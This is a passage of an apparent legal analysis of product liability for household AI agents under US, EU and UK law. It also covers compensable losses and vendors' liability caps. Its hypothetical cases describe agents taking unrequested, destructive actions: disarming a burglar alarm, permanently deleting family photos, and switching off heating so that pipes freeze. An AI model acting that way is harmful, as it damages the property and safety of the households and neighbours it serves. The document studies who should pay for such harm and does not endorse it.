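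The developer has two better objections. One is that the alternative design might create its own dangers, which matter because the test compares the overall safety of the designs. For example, an alarm that stays armed until somebody finds a phone could bring the police to the house for nothing, but that nuisance doesn't outweigh leaving the home unprotected.

The other objection is that the prompt might not have prevented the loss, just as Davidov's prompt did not save his photos. A prompt the model writes may describe the model's goal rather than the command it is about to send. In a better alternative design, the alarm's own app would show "Disarm the burglar alarm?" whenever it received a disarm command. A family that only wanted a quiet evening would then probably refuse.

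PHOTOS and HEATING also have cheap alternatives. The agent could hold deleted files for 30 days before removing them permanently, which would take some storage, and it could keep an empty house from falling below a set temperature in winter. The developer's best argument in PHOTOS is that some users want files gone immediately, for privacy or to free up space, but the developer could make immediate deletion an opt-in setting.

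States don't all follow section 2(b). Florida's supreme court rejected the requirement of an alternative design in 2015 and focuses on what ordinary consumers expect. California lets plaintiffs rely on either consumer expectations or a weighing of risks and benefits. If they choose the second, they only have to show that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family in *Raine*, another suit over ChatGPT, relies partly on consumer expectations. That approach suits ALARM well because jurors need no expert to tell them that muting notifications should not disarm an alarm, though they might need one to judge how an agent should handle a vague request about energy bills.

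### Why a warning claim is weaker

A product can also be defective because the seller failed to give a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. The developer in ALARM could have warned customers that the agent sometimes confuses notifications with alarms. The family would argue that they would have kept the agent away from the alarm if they had been warned.

In Garcia, the Florida court explained that plaintiffs cannot blame their harm on a warning's wording if they did not read the warning or already knew of the danger. Most people skip the text that appears when they install software, so a developer can defeat many failure-to-warn claims by displaying a notice there. However, the court did not require Garcia to show a history of heeding warnings before suing.

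But a warning does not normally excuse a bad design. If a developer can add a confirmation prompt cheaply, it should do so rather than rely on a warning in the manual. The third Restatement also recognises a duty to warn after the sale if the seller learns of a serious risk and can reach its customers. That duty may be more demanding for a software company than for a toaster manufacturer, because the software company can message every user in minutes. A developer that had received ten reports of wrongly disarmed alarms and told nobody would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

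### How strict American liability is likely to be

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the Axios article that reports Calo's view, describes this as harder for plaintiffs, especially while the industry is still working out what safety practices are reasonable. Calo adds that negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

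In *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster relies on Garcia to describe the law as more favourable to plaintiffs. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies, tells Axios that existing product and consumer law can address much of the problem. He has an obvious interest in that being true, and the companies have an obvious interest in denying it.

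For household agents, the disagreement matters less than it appears to. Although lawyers call liability under section 2(b) strict, a plaintiff still has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and a negligence claim would rely on much the same evidence. In ALARM, the missing prompt would support either claim. The difference matters more when the developer tested the agent thoroughly and still missed the problem, because that testing helps the developer defend against a negligence claim but does not make an unsafe design safe.

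Calo's view also leaves room for courts to infer fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's data. An agent that disarms an alarm in response to a request about notifications looks like a similar case. An agent that turns off the heating to save money looks less similar, because it could have understood the request but failed to consider the risk of the pipes freezing.

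### Software under the European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4), a point that is in doubt in American law. Recital 13, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, says this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules would cover an agent that caused pipes to freeze but not an e-book that gave bad advice about pipes.

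Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. That probably protects the foundation that looks after OpenClaw. A company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would be liable for defects in OpenClaw too. A developer that offers free software in exchange for users' personal data is also acting commercially, so it is not exempt unless it uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.

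Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular customer does expect. It concerns safety rather than quality, so an agent that books the wrong restaurant is not defective in this sense, even though it is a poor product.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists several that bear on household agents:

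- how the developer presents the agent, including its design and instructions
- reasonably foreseeable use, which extends to ordinary lapses of concentration and to the behaviour of children
- the agent's ability to keep learning or gain new features
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people connect to it
- safety and cybersecurity requirements, and any recalls
- the needs of the people for whom the maker intends the product

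A claimant does not formally have to propose an alternative design, although judges will surely want to know whether the agent could have asked before disarming. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Warnings help the developer less than they do in the United States, because under recital 31 a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

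This standard favours the families in all three cases. The public can expect an agent not to disarm a burglar alarm unless asked, and not to permanently destroy photos while tidying up. HEATING is a closer case, because the family did want lower bills. But recital 32 specifically mentions smart homes, and a developer that connects its agent to thermostats can expect some of them to be in cold places.

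### An alarm that obeys the wrong command

Under one factor in Article 7, courts must consider any failure of "a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as the example. The factor clearly covers the burglar alarm in ALARM, but it is less clear that it covers the agent that switched the alarm off.

The words "very purpose" most naturally describe a product that exists to prevent damage. A household agent does many things, most of them unrelated to safety, so on that reading, controlling a safety device is not enough to make it a safety product. Otherwise, a general-purpose phone would become one when somebody installed an alarm app. A developer that advertised its agent as a guard for the home would be in a weaker position, because courts also consider how a maker presents its product.

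The factor may not help much against the alarm's maker either. The alarm obeyed a valid command, and people need to be able to switch alarms off, so the maker would argue that its product did what it should. The family would reply that an alarm does not protect a home very well if any connected program can silence it without a code. That reply is stronger if the maker knew that customers were connecting AI agents.

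The agent may also count as a component of the alarm. If it does, a defect in the agent can make the whole alarm defective, and Article 8 then makes both the alarm's manufacturer and the agent's developer liable. If it doesn't, the family can still sue the developer under the general standard in Article 7. The special factor would have made the family's argument easier, but it is one of several circumstances, not a requirement.

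### When the device maker answers for the agent

Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, including a company that puts its own name on a product made by someone else. Buying the model elsewhere therefore doesn't free the developer of a household agent from liability. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the main manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases from a company that handled storage and delivery. A shop or other distributor is liable only if it fails to name one of these businesses, or its own supplier, within a month of a request.

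A device maker may have to pay for harm caused by an agent it did not make. Recital 17 extends liability to a digital service if the device would lose one of its functions without it, and gives the example of a voice assistant that controls products. The service must also be within the device maker's control. Under recital 18, this includes any service the maker authorises or presents as part of its product, even if another company supplies it. But the maker is not responsible merely because it makes a connection technically possible, recommends certain brands or does not forbid them.

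| How the agent reached the alarm | Does the alarm maker answer for the agent's defects? |
|---|---|
| The alarm maker supplies the agent itself | Yes |
| The box advertises control by a named partner's agent as a feature | Probably |
| The maker approves the agent after testing it but does not advertise it | Uncertain |
| The maker's website recommends several compatible agents | No, if it does nothing more |
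| A hobbyist connects an agent through Home Assistant | No |

It will probably often be unclear whether a device maker has authorised another company's software. Makers of smart devices often test and certify such software before allowing it to connect. That looks like authorisation, which creates liability, but the maker could argue that it only checked and recommended the software. If courts treat certification as consent, they could perversely encourage cautious makers to publish an open connection and test nothing.

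A maker that is not liable for the agent can still be liable for a defect in its own device. Article 7 requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products on that device. In HEATING, a thermostat that accepts an "off" command in January without any frost protection could be defective no matter which program sent it. The neighbour could then sue the thermostat's maker, the developer or both, because Article 12 makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

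Under Article 13, the burglars' act does not reduce what these companies owe for a defective product, although the family's own fault may. If the family again bears 20% of the fault in ALARM, the developer could owe $11,200 of the $14,000, to the extent that Article 6 covers the loss. An American developer would owe that much only in some states.

### Getting the logs and proving the defect

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. That is difficult when the only record is on the developer's servers. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets. The family in HEATING, for example, could receive a readable list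 of the commands that the agent sent to the thermostat.

The family still needs evidence that makes its case plausible, such as a notification that the agent had changed the heating. An unexplained burst pipe might not be enough if the house has four connected programs.

Under Article 10, a court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer withholds evidence it should disclose. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of damage, which under recital 46 includes failing to keep logs that the law requires. The presumption also applies if the agent obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes, the same kind of accident that led Justice Traynor to argue for strict liability in 1944.

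The agent's action in ALARM could fairly be called an obvious malfunction, since nobody had asked for it. The same is not true of HEATING, because turning off the heating is one way to cut a bill. The family in HEATING would probably rely on another presumption, which helps claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity. Such claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to recital 48, they do not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the link hard to prove.

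The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. For example, a complete log showing that a teenager turned off the heating by hand would end the case against the developer. Developers therefore have a reason to keep good records, because a developer with no records may be unable to rebut a presumption.

### Defences that software makers lose

Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product. A kettle maker, for example, is not responsible for a fault that a repair shop introduces years later. Article 11 of the European Union's directive keeps this defence but removes it for software, updates and connected services that remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, and nearly every developer of a household agent can.

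The developer is responsible if an update makes a safe agent dangerous, or if an agent becomes dangerous because the developer did not supply an update needed for safety. If the developer supplied the update and the family carelessly failed to install it, the family may receive less compensation or none. Families can rarely choose whether to install updates for agents that run in the cloud.

Developers keep the development risk defence. It applies if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was within the developer's control did not allow anyone to discover the defect, regardless of what the developer's own staff knew. The defence therefore becomes harder to use as knowledge advances if an agent stays under the developer's control for years.

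This defence seems unlikely to succeed in the three cases. Agents have already deleted the wrong files in published incidents, and anyone could discover by testing that an agent confuses two meanings of "notifications". The defence might work if the harm came from a wholly new way of attacking agents. Countries may also abolish the defence for specific types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

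A model maker has an extra defence as a component supplier. It is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the developer's instructions. If the developer let the agent control alarms without requiring the user to confirm, the model maker can argue that the defect was in the product's design rather than the model. The developer would reply that the model misunderstood a simple sentence. Both could be right, and then both may be liable.

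### Which agents the new rules cover

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which meant that neither the old directive nor the new one covered products first sold on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this on 7 May.

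A directive is an instruction to governments, so a family cannot enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows. If that failed, the family might have a claim against the state for the delay, but compensation would be slow.

Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. This cutoff is harder to apply to a household agent than to a kettle, because the agent may change every week. A developer might launch an agent in January 2026 and still sell it in 2027. Under recital 40 of the new directive, a substantially updated product counts as a new product from the day of the update. Where no more specific product safety rule applies, an update is substantial if it changes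 the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

Fixing a spelling mistake would leave the agent under the old rules, but an update that gave it control over burglar alarms for the first time would probably bring it under the new ones. The old rules could still apply if the developer had foreseen alarm control in its first risk assessment, because the update would then not meet the definition. Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify, since the new model might be safer on average and still create a hazard that the old one did not have.

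Coverage may also depend on when a customer signed up. The European Commission's guidance on product rules treats each unit, rather than each type of product, as reaching the market separately. If courts apply that to subscriptions, a family that signs up on 10 December 2026 is covered, but neighbours who signed up for the same agent in November may not be. The sign-up date should matter less as developers replace their agents, but it could decide the first few cases.

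Britain has not adopted the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 directive and defines a product as goods or electricity, so a British family with a cloud-based agent faces roughly the same uncertainty as an American one.

### Proposals to change the rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, then withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament is split over whether to revive it. The product directive already covers most claims against developers, so a revival would matter more to people suing someone who used an agent carelessly.

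In the United States, federal legislation is less advanced. In the autumn of 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that cause harm (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The most detailed bill, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* of September 2025, would make developers of AI systems liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals could sue in federal court, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would largely end the argument over whether software is a product, because it covers AI systems by name.

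Durbin and Hawley define a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes. Under their bill, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer, and must then try to recover the money from it. In HEATING, a family that used an agent from a bankrupt start-up could owe the neighbour the full $8,000, even though it had no part in the agent's design.

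## Which losses the law compensates

A family that proves its agent was defective must also show that it suffered a kind of loss that product liability covers. A flooded carpet qualifies almost everywhere, whereas an emptied bank account usually doesn't. Lawyers distinguish five kinds of loss:

- Bodily injury is physical harm to a person, such as a guest's burns after the agent silences a smoke alarm.
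- Damage to other property is harm to anything except the defective product, such as the soaked floors in HEATING.
- Damage to the product itself includes an agent corrupting its own settings until it no longer works.
- Lost data means deleted or corrupted files, as in PHOTOS.
- Pure financial loss is money lost without any injury or damage behind it, such as a payment the agent sends to the wrong person.

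The same expense can belong to different categories depending on its cause. If a pipe bursts and the family stays in a hotel while the floors dry, the hotel bill results from property damage, and courts generally add it to the claim. If the house is too cold to sleep in but nothing is damaged, the hotel bill is a pure financial loss.

Bodily injury is the least disputed loss. American, European and British law let the injured guest claim medical bills, lost earnings and compensation for pain. The European Union's product liability directive also covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised and certified. Recital 21 describes this as harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment, so ordinary distress over lost photos would not qualify, though diagnosed depression might.

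### The economic loss rule

In the United States, the economic loss rule bars claims in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability, when the only loss is financial or the only damage is to the product itself. *The Economic Loss Rule* (2015) illustrates this with a toaster. Anyone injured when it explodes can sue the seller in tort, but a buyer whose toaster fails to toast has to rely on the contract.

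The leading case is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Companies that had chartered four supertankers with faulty turbines sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no tort claim because the turbines had damaged only themselves.

Justice Blackmun feared that contract law would "drown in a sea of tort" if tort law covered financial loss from products that don't work as expected. Companies can agree on who bears the risk of such a loss, with the buyer paying less for accepting more of it, and they can insure against it. Tort liability for financial loss would also be hard to contain. If companies that charter ships could recover their lost income, the companies that hired the ships from them might claim too, and then those companies' customers.

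The decision applied maritime law to commercial buyers, so it does not bind a state court hearing a family's claim. But it followed a 1965 California case about a defective truck, and most states had already adopted that case's approach. Part of the reasoning fits families badly, because Blackmun assumed that the two sides had similar bargaining power, and families don't negotiate the terms of a $20-a-month subscription.

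HEATING satisfies the rule easily, because the floors and the neighbour's flat are not part of the agent. In a 2021 case about a burning tractor, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, explained that Iowa law allows no product claim if the fire damages only the tractor. Iowa law generally allows a claim for other property that burns.

### Whether deleted files are property in the United States

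PHOTOS is harder because the developer would probably cite the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Transp. Corp. of Am., Inc. v. Int'l Bus. Machines Corp.* (1994). A trucking company agreed to buy an IBM computer system for about $541,000, and a disk drive failed within a year. The company claimed about $473,000, of which only $4,565 was for lost data and replacement media. The court held that the data had become part of the computer system, so its loss was damage to the product itself. The trucking company's nightly backups counted against it because they showed it knew the drive might fail.

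The family has a good argument that the IBM case is different, because the data there was on the product that failed. A household agent is usually a separate product from the laptop, and the photos were probably on the laptop before the family got the agent. The Eighth Circuit also accepted that a tort claim would have been available if the drive had started a fire that damaged property outside the computer system. When an agent deletes someone's photos, the loss seems closer to that fire damage than to data lost because a disk wore out.

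A later case, *Saratoga Fishing* (1997), supports the family by analogy. The US Supreme Court held that equipment a ship's first user had added before selling the ship was "other property", not part of the defective ship. Photos are also something the user added. The analogy is imperfect because the case involved physical equipment and maritime law.

The rule about integrated products could also affect HEATING if a builder sold the house with the agent already installed. The IBM decision relied on a Minnesota case in which defective bricks damaged a building, and the court treated the building as a single product. The developer could likewise argue that the house and its agent were one product. But the neighbour bought neither, so this argument should not affect the $8,000 claim.

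Even if photos are separate from the agent, the developer can argue that they are not tangible property. A Massachusetts trial court took a broader view on 19 February 2026 in *Calvary v. Wasabi*. According to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*, a hacker deleted all of a design company's cloud data, and the company paid a $4 million ransom to recover it. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that the complete loss was "sufficiently tangible to qualify as property damage". The judge distinguished earlier cases in which hackers had seen or copied data but the owners still had it.

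The Calvary ruling only allowed the negligence claims to continue. The defendants had not disputed that data is property, and the judge stressed how much a technology business depends on its data. A family could rely on the ruling's point about complete loss, but would have to persuade another judge that it applies to holiday pictures.

Courts are less willing to award compensation when software simply stops working. White and Williams' *Economic loss doctrine limits recovery in Illinois cyberattack litigation* describes a 2025 federal case about a car dealership that lost access to its software after the supplier had a data breach. The court treated the dealership's losses as purely economic.

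Damage to physical equipment can strengthen a claim. In *Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance* (2020), a federal court in West Virginia accepted that a hospital had alleged "tangible property damage" when it said malware had left its computers "shut down and destroyed". The court was interpreting an exception to a contract's liability limits, not deciding whether files are property. In PHOTOS, the laptop still works, so the family can't easily make the same argument.

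FindLaw describes a 2002 New Mexico appeal decision that treated computer data as tangible property under a business's liability insurance. The trial judge had found that the data had a physical location and took up space. That is true of the photos too, but "property" may mean something different in an insurance policy than in tort law. Home insurers also have their own rules on data.

The family's contract with the developer is another obstacle to a negligence claim. In *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020), an engineering firm lost valuable test data because its IT contractor had not backed it up properly. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire rejected the firm's negligence claim because the contractor's duty to make backups came only from the contract. The family in PHOTOS can reply that its developer actively deleted the files, and that everyone has a duty not to destroy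 other people's belongings, with or without a contract.

The closest consumer case is *Riordan et al v. Western Digital Corporation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). In June 2021, hackers wiped storage drives that people kept at home. Kevin Riordan lost hundreds of thousands of photos and videos, some from the mid-1990s, according to the complaint. The judge dismissed the negligence claim because the customers had not identified the flaw that let the hackers in, but allowed them to try again.

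In a proposed class action over a cyberattack, Western Digital chose not to challenge the negligence claim at the stage when the court dismissed all the others, as Inside Class Actions' *Multiple claims dismissed from putative class action involving cyber attack* (2024) reports. The company had also accepted that permanently losing the data was a real enough injury to bring a lawsuit. Neither decision settled whether family photos are property, so that remains arguable in American law.

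### What the European directive covers

This debate doesn't arise under the directive because Article 6 lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property. Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive and includes the cost of recovering them. The $2,500 invoice in PHOTOS is therefore a compensable loss if the agent was defective and the photos had no professional use.

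If the family can recover the files for free, for example from a backup, it may have suffered no material loss. Davidov got his photos back through Apple in February 2026, so he would have had little to claim under this rule. Under Recital 20, the same applies if the company restores the files. A developer that keeps deleted files for 30 days could therefore restore them instead of paying compensation, probably at a much lower cost.

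Article 6 excludes damage to the defective product itself. It also excludes damage to a larger product if that product's manufacturer integrated or connected the defective part, or consented to someone else doing so. If an alarm maker authorises an agent as a component and the agent permanently disables the alarm, the family can't use the directive to claim the price of the alarm. It might be able to if it had connected the same agent without the maker's involvement. The exclusion doesn't cover damage to the door or the family's other belongings.

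Only human beings can claim for their own losses under the directive. If a property company owned the flat below in HEATING, it would need another legal basis for its claim. A neighbour who owned the flat could claim for the ceiling and carpets, but not for a printer used exclusively for work.

If the damage is of a covered kind, Article 6 extends compensation to all material losses that result from it, such as a hotel bill after a flood. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination when they occur on their own. A family can still bring a contract or negligence claim under national law, where the rules may be more generous.

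Victims can recover non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, only if the losses result from covered damage and national law compensates them. A burned guest will usually receive something for pain, but a family distressed by losing its photos may receive nothing, depending on the country.

### When an agent loses money

Banks have begun to address a loss that product liability mostly doesn't cover. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, set out the bank's position on outside agents during an earnings call on 13 October 2026 (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*).

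JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the European directive, under which a company that sells a defective agent will owe compensation for injuries and deleted personal files. JPMorgan expects customers who give an agent their login details to bear the resulting money losses.

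Suppose an agent sends $5,000 to a fraudster. The loss is purely financial, so the directive does not apply, and the American economic loss rule would probably bar a tort claim against the developer. The family could still sue for breach of contract, if the developer's terms allow it, or ask the bank to refund the money.

American law, not Dimon's warning, determines whether the bank must refund the money. The law limits what customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule refers to a "person", so a customer could argue that it does not cover software. A bank would probably reply that the customer gave the password to the company behind the agent.

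A developer might have to pay for $5,000 of water damage but not for $5,000 that its agent gave away, even if the same careless design caused both losses.

### Whether stolen goods count as damaged

Article 6 of the directive covers "damage to, or destruction of" property and does not mention theft. In ALARM, the $2,000 door is clearly damaged, but the stolen goods, worth $12,000, may be intact, so the directive may not cover their loss.

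A developer would rely on those words. It could add that Article 6 covers "only" the listed types of damage and that Article 3 prevents member states from widening the directive's protection. The family would reply that the directive is meant to protect people's property, and that a stolen necklace is as useless to its owner as a crushed one. They could also cite Article 7, which mentions products whose purpose is to prevent damage, and argue that it would be odd to count an alarm among them if its failure could never lead to compensation for stolen goods.

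The directive covers all material losses resulting from damage to property, so the family could also argue that the theft resulted from the damage the burglars did to the door to get in. This argument is ingenious but a little strained, and it would fail if the burglars had climbed through an open window. The literal reading seems slightly stronger, although the EU's Court of Justice may well prefer one that protects consumers.

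Most of the claim could depend on whether the goods count. If the family bears 20% of the fault, the developer owes $11,200 with the goods included and $1,600 without them. The family could still claim for the goods under national contract or negligence law, but it would lose the advantages of strict liability.

British law is clearer on whether theft counts. Section 5 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "loss of or damage to" property, and in ordinary speech, people whose property is stolen have lost it. The developer could argue that courts should read the Act more narrowly because it implements the 1985 European directive, which refers to damage and destruction. But that reading would leave the words "loss of" with very little effect. A British family would still have to show that a cloud-based agent is a product under the Act.

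Ordinary English law has long compensated victims of theft. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal made the decorator pay because burglary was the very risk he should have guarded against. The case shows that the loss of stolen goods is tangible enough to compensate, although an agent's developer is not in the same position as a decorator alone in someone's house.

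It is unclear whether American law would treat the loss of stolen goods as physical harm. In *Audio Odyssey* (2004), the Eighth Circuit applied Iowa law to a business whose stock had been seized and never returned. The court held that being deprived of the stock was an economic loss, not physical harm, so the negligence claim failed. A developer could make the same argument about the stolen goods in ALARM. The family would answer that burglary is different from a seizure in a business dispute, and that it lost its own possessions, not the benefit of a bargain. The family's argument seems stronger, but a court might not accept it.

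### What irreplaceable photos are worth

A recovery firm's invoice is easy to value, but the photos it could not save have no market price because nobody would pay much for a stranger's family photos. If courts used market value alone, they would award almost nothing for the most important part of the loss in PHOTOS.

American courts sometimes use the value to the owner instead. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), a shop lost 32 reels of a family's home movies. The Washington Supreme Court upheld an award of $7,500 (more than $30,000 in today's money) and refused to limit the family to the price of blank film. The court did exclude "unusual" sentimental value, but that distinction is hard to apply to films that a family values only because they show its children.

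Mieske helps the family in PHOTOS, but the lost reels were physical objects that the shop had agreed to look after. Other states may allow less compensation, and a court that doesn't consider digital files property would not consider their value at all. The number of files is also a poor measure of the loss, because ten thousand nearly identical holiday pictures could matter less than one photo of a grandparent.

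Real data-recovery costs show that the $2,500 figure is at least plausible. In the Western Digital case, specialists quoted one customer between $1,200 and about $2,400 and warned that any recovered files would probably lack names and folders. Another customer paid Best Buy $400 and got nothing back, according to the complaint summarised by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The claim should still include the cost of a reasonable attempt that failed, although the developer may argue that a second or third attempt was hopeless.

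In the European Union, member states decide how to calculate compensation. The family might recover the cost of replacing the deleted album by scanning old prints or collecting copies from relatives, since those are material expenses. Compensation for the lost memories depends on national law. German law generally limits compensation for non-material loss to harms such as bodily injury. French courts have been more generous and could award the family more for the same loss. In 1962, they compensated the owner of a horse called Lunus for the distress of losing it.

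British families would first have to argue that the photos are property or that deleting them damaged the laptop, because section 5 does not mention data. The second argument has some support in *R v. Whiteley* (1991), where the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage, reasoning that altering the magnetic particles on a disk had damaged the disk. However, Parliament had by then created a separate offence for tampering with computers, and courts might not extend the reasoning to a product claim. Families also cannot recover under the Act for property damage worth £275 or less.

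### A laptop used for home and work

Many people work and store their photos on the same machine. The directive covers damage to the laptop itself in such cases, because it excludes only property used exclusively for work. But Recital 22 rules out compensation for data with any professional use, even if it also has a private one, to avoid too many lawsuits.

If an agent ruins the laptop by overheating it, the family can claim for the machine. They can't claim for a spreadsheet the agent deletes if the file combines household bills with freelance invoices. The photos on that laptop should still be covered, because the test depends on how the data itself was used. Tassos M could claim for his holiday pictures, but not for any photos he used in his design business.

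One recovery bill may cover both kinds of file. Suppose the $2,500 fee is for restoring a whole drive, and 80% of the files on it are private. The developer could offer $2,000, while the family could argue that it would have paid the full fee to save the photos alone. The family's argument seems right if the recovery firm charges by the drive, but the developer's offer seems fairer if the firm charges by the file. The directive leaves this calculation to national courts.

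The British Act instead covers damage to property only if the property is of a type that people ordinarily use privately and the claimant intends it mainly for private use. A laptop used for work one day a week would qualify, but one used for work every weekday might not. American product law has no equivalent exclusion for work files, though courts often apply the economic loss rule more strictly to businesses.

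### The three cases under each legal system

The table assumes that the family or neighbour has proved a defect, and that the agent counts as a product in the United States and the United Kingdom. It covers only product liability and leaves out shared fault and contract terms.

| Loss | United States | European Union, new directive | United Kingdom, 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM: broken door, $2,000 | Settled: covered | Settled: covered | Settled: covered |
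| ALARM: stolen goods, $12,000 | Arguable, probably covered | Arguable, the wording favours the developer | Probably covered as "loss of" property |
| PHOTOS: recovery fee, $2,500 | Arguable, courts disagree about data | Settled: covered if the photos had no professional use | Arguable, and difficult for the family |
| PHOTOS: pictures nobody can recover | Arguable, and hard to value | Settled that data counts; its value depends on national law | Arguable, and hard to value |
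| HEATING: damage at home, $30,000 | Settled: covered, unless the agent came as part of the house | Settled: covered | Settled: covered |
| HEATING: neighbour's flat, $8,000 | Settled: covered | Settled: covered if a person owns the damaged property and does not use it only for work | Settled: covered if the property is mainly for private use |

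## Disclaimers, liability caps and arbitration clauses

A family that can prove both a defect and a compensable loss may still recover very little, because it accepted the developer's terms of service when it installed the agent. In ALARM, the $11,200 that a developer would owe under the ordinary rules could shrink to $50. Suppliers rely on four kinds of clause and usually combine them:

- A disclaimer of warranty denies promises about quality that the law would otherwise read into the sale, such as the promise that an agent is fit for ordinary use.
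- An exclusion of damages leaves the family's claim alive but removes some kinds of loss from it, such as lost data.
- A liability cap limits the total that the supplier pays, whatever the losses were.
- An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It usually comes with a class action waiver, which stops customers from suing as a group.

A family that defeats either the liability cap or the arbitration clause may still be bound by the other. The cap would limit how much the family can recover, and the arbitration clause could require it to pursue its claim alone before an arbitrator.

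### What American customers agree to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) explicitly cover what Claude does on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Anthropic calls these "Actions" and makes the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". Users also accept that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should check them independently, which is hard to do when a command deletes a folder in under a second. The terms exclude damages of every kind, even direct ones, and also cap Anthropic's total liability, presumably in case a court rejects the exclusion.

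OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make users responsible for "Content", meaning what they type and what the system produces. That wording suits a chatbot better than an agent. The terms also exclude damages for loss of data, which directly covers a case like PHOTOS.

Google (2026) has the highest minimum cap of the four companies, and its terms cover Nest devices as well as software. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, an exception missing from Anthropic's and OpenAI's American terms. Google's general terms do not make consumers responsible for an agent's actions, but the terms of *Gemini Enterprise*, a business product, make customers "solely responsible" for configuring their agents.

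Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's liability at a flat $50, less than the full price of three months of Alexa+. Amazon warns customers that Alexa may get things wrong by "taking an action different from what you requested", which closely matches ALARM. The warning could hurt Amazon in court, because it shows that the company foresaw this kind of mistake.

OpenClaw uses the MIT License, a short text common in free software. OpenClaw's developers supply the program "as is" and accept no liability for "any claim, damages or other liability". This disclaimer is easier to defend when the program is given away. OpenClaw also needs a model, and an American family that connects it to Claude with a developer key comes under Anthropic's commercial terms instead of its consumer terms.

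The last column of the table assumes that the family has paid $20 a month for at least a year, except for OpenClaw.

| Supplier and date of US terms | Liability cap | Where disputes go | Most the supplier pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco | $120 |
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Individual arbitration or small claims court | $240 |
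| Google, 30 July 2026 | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County | $240 |
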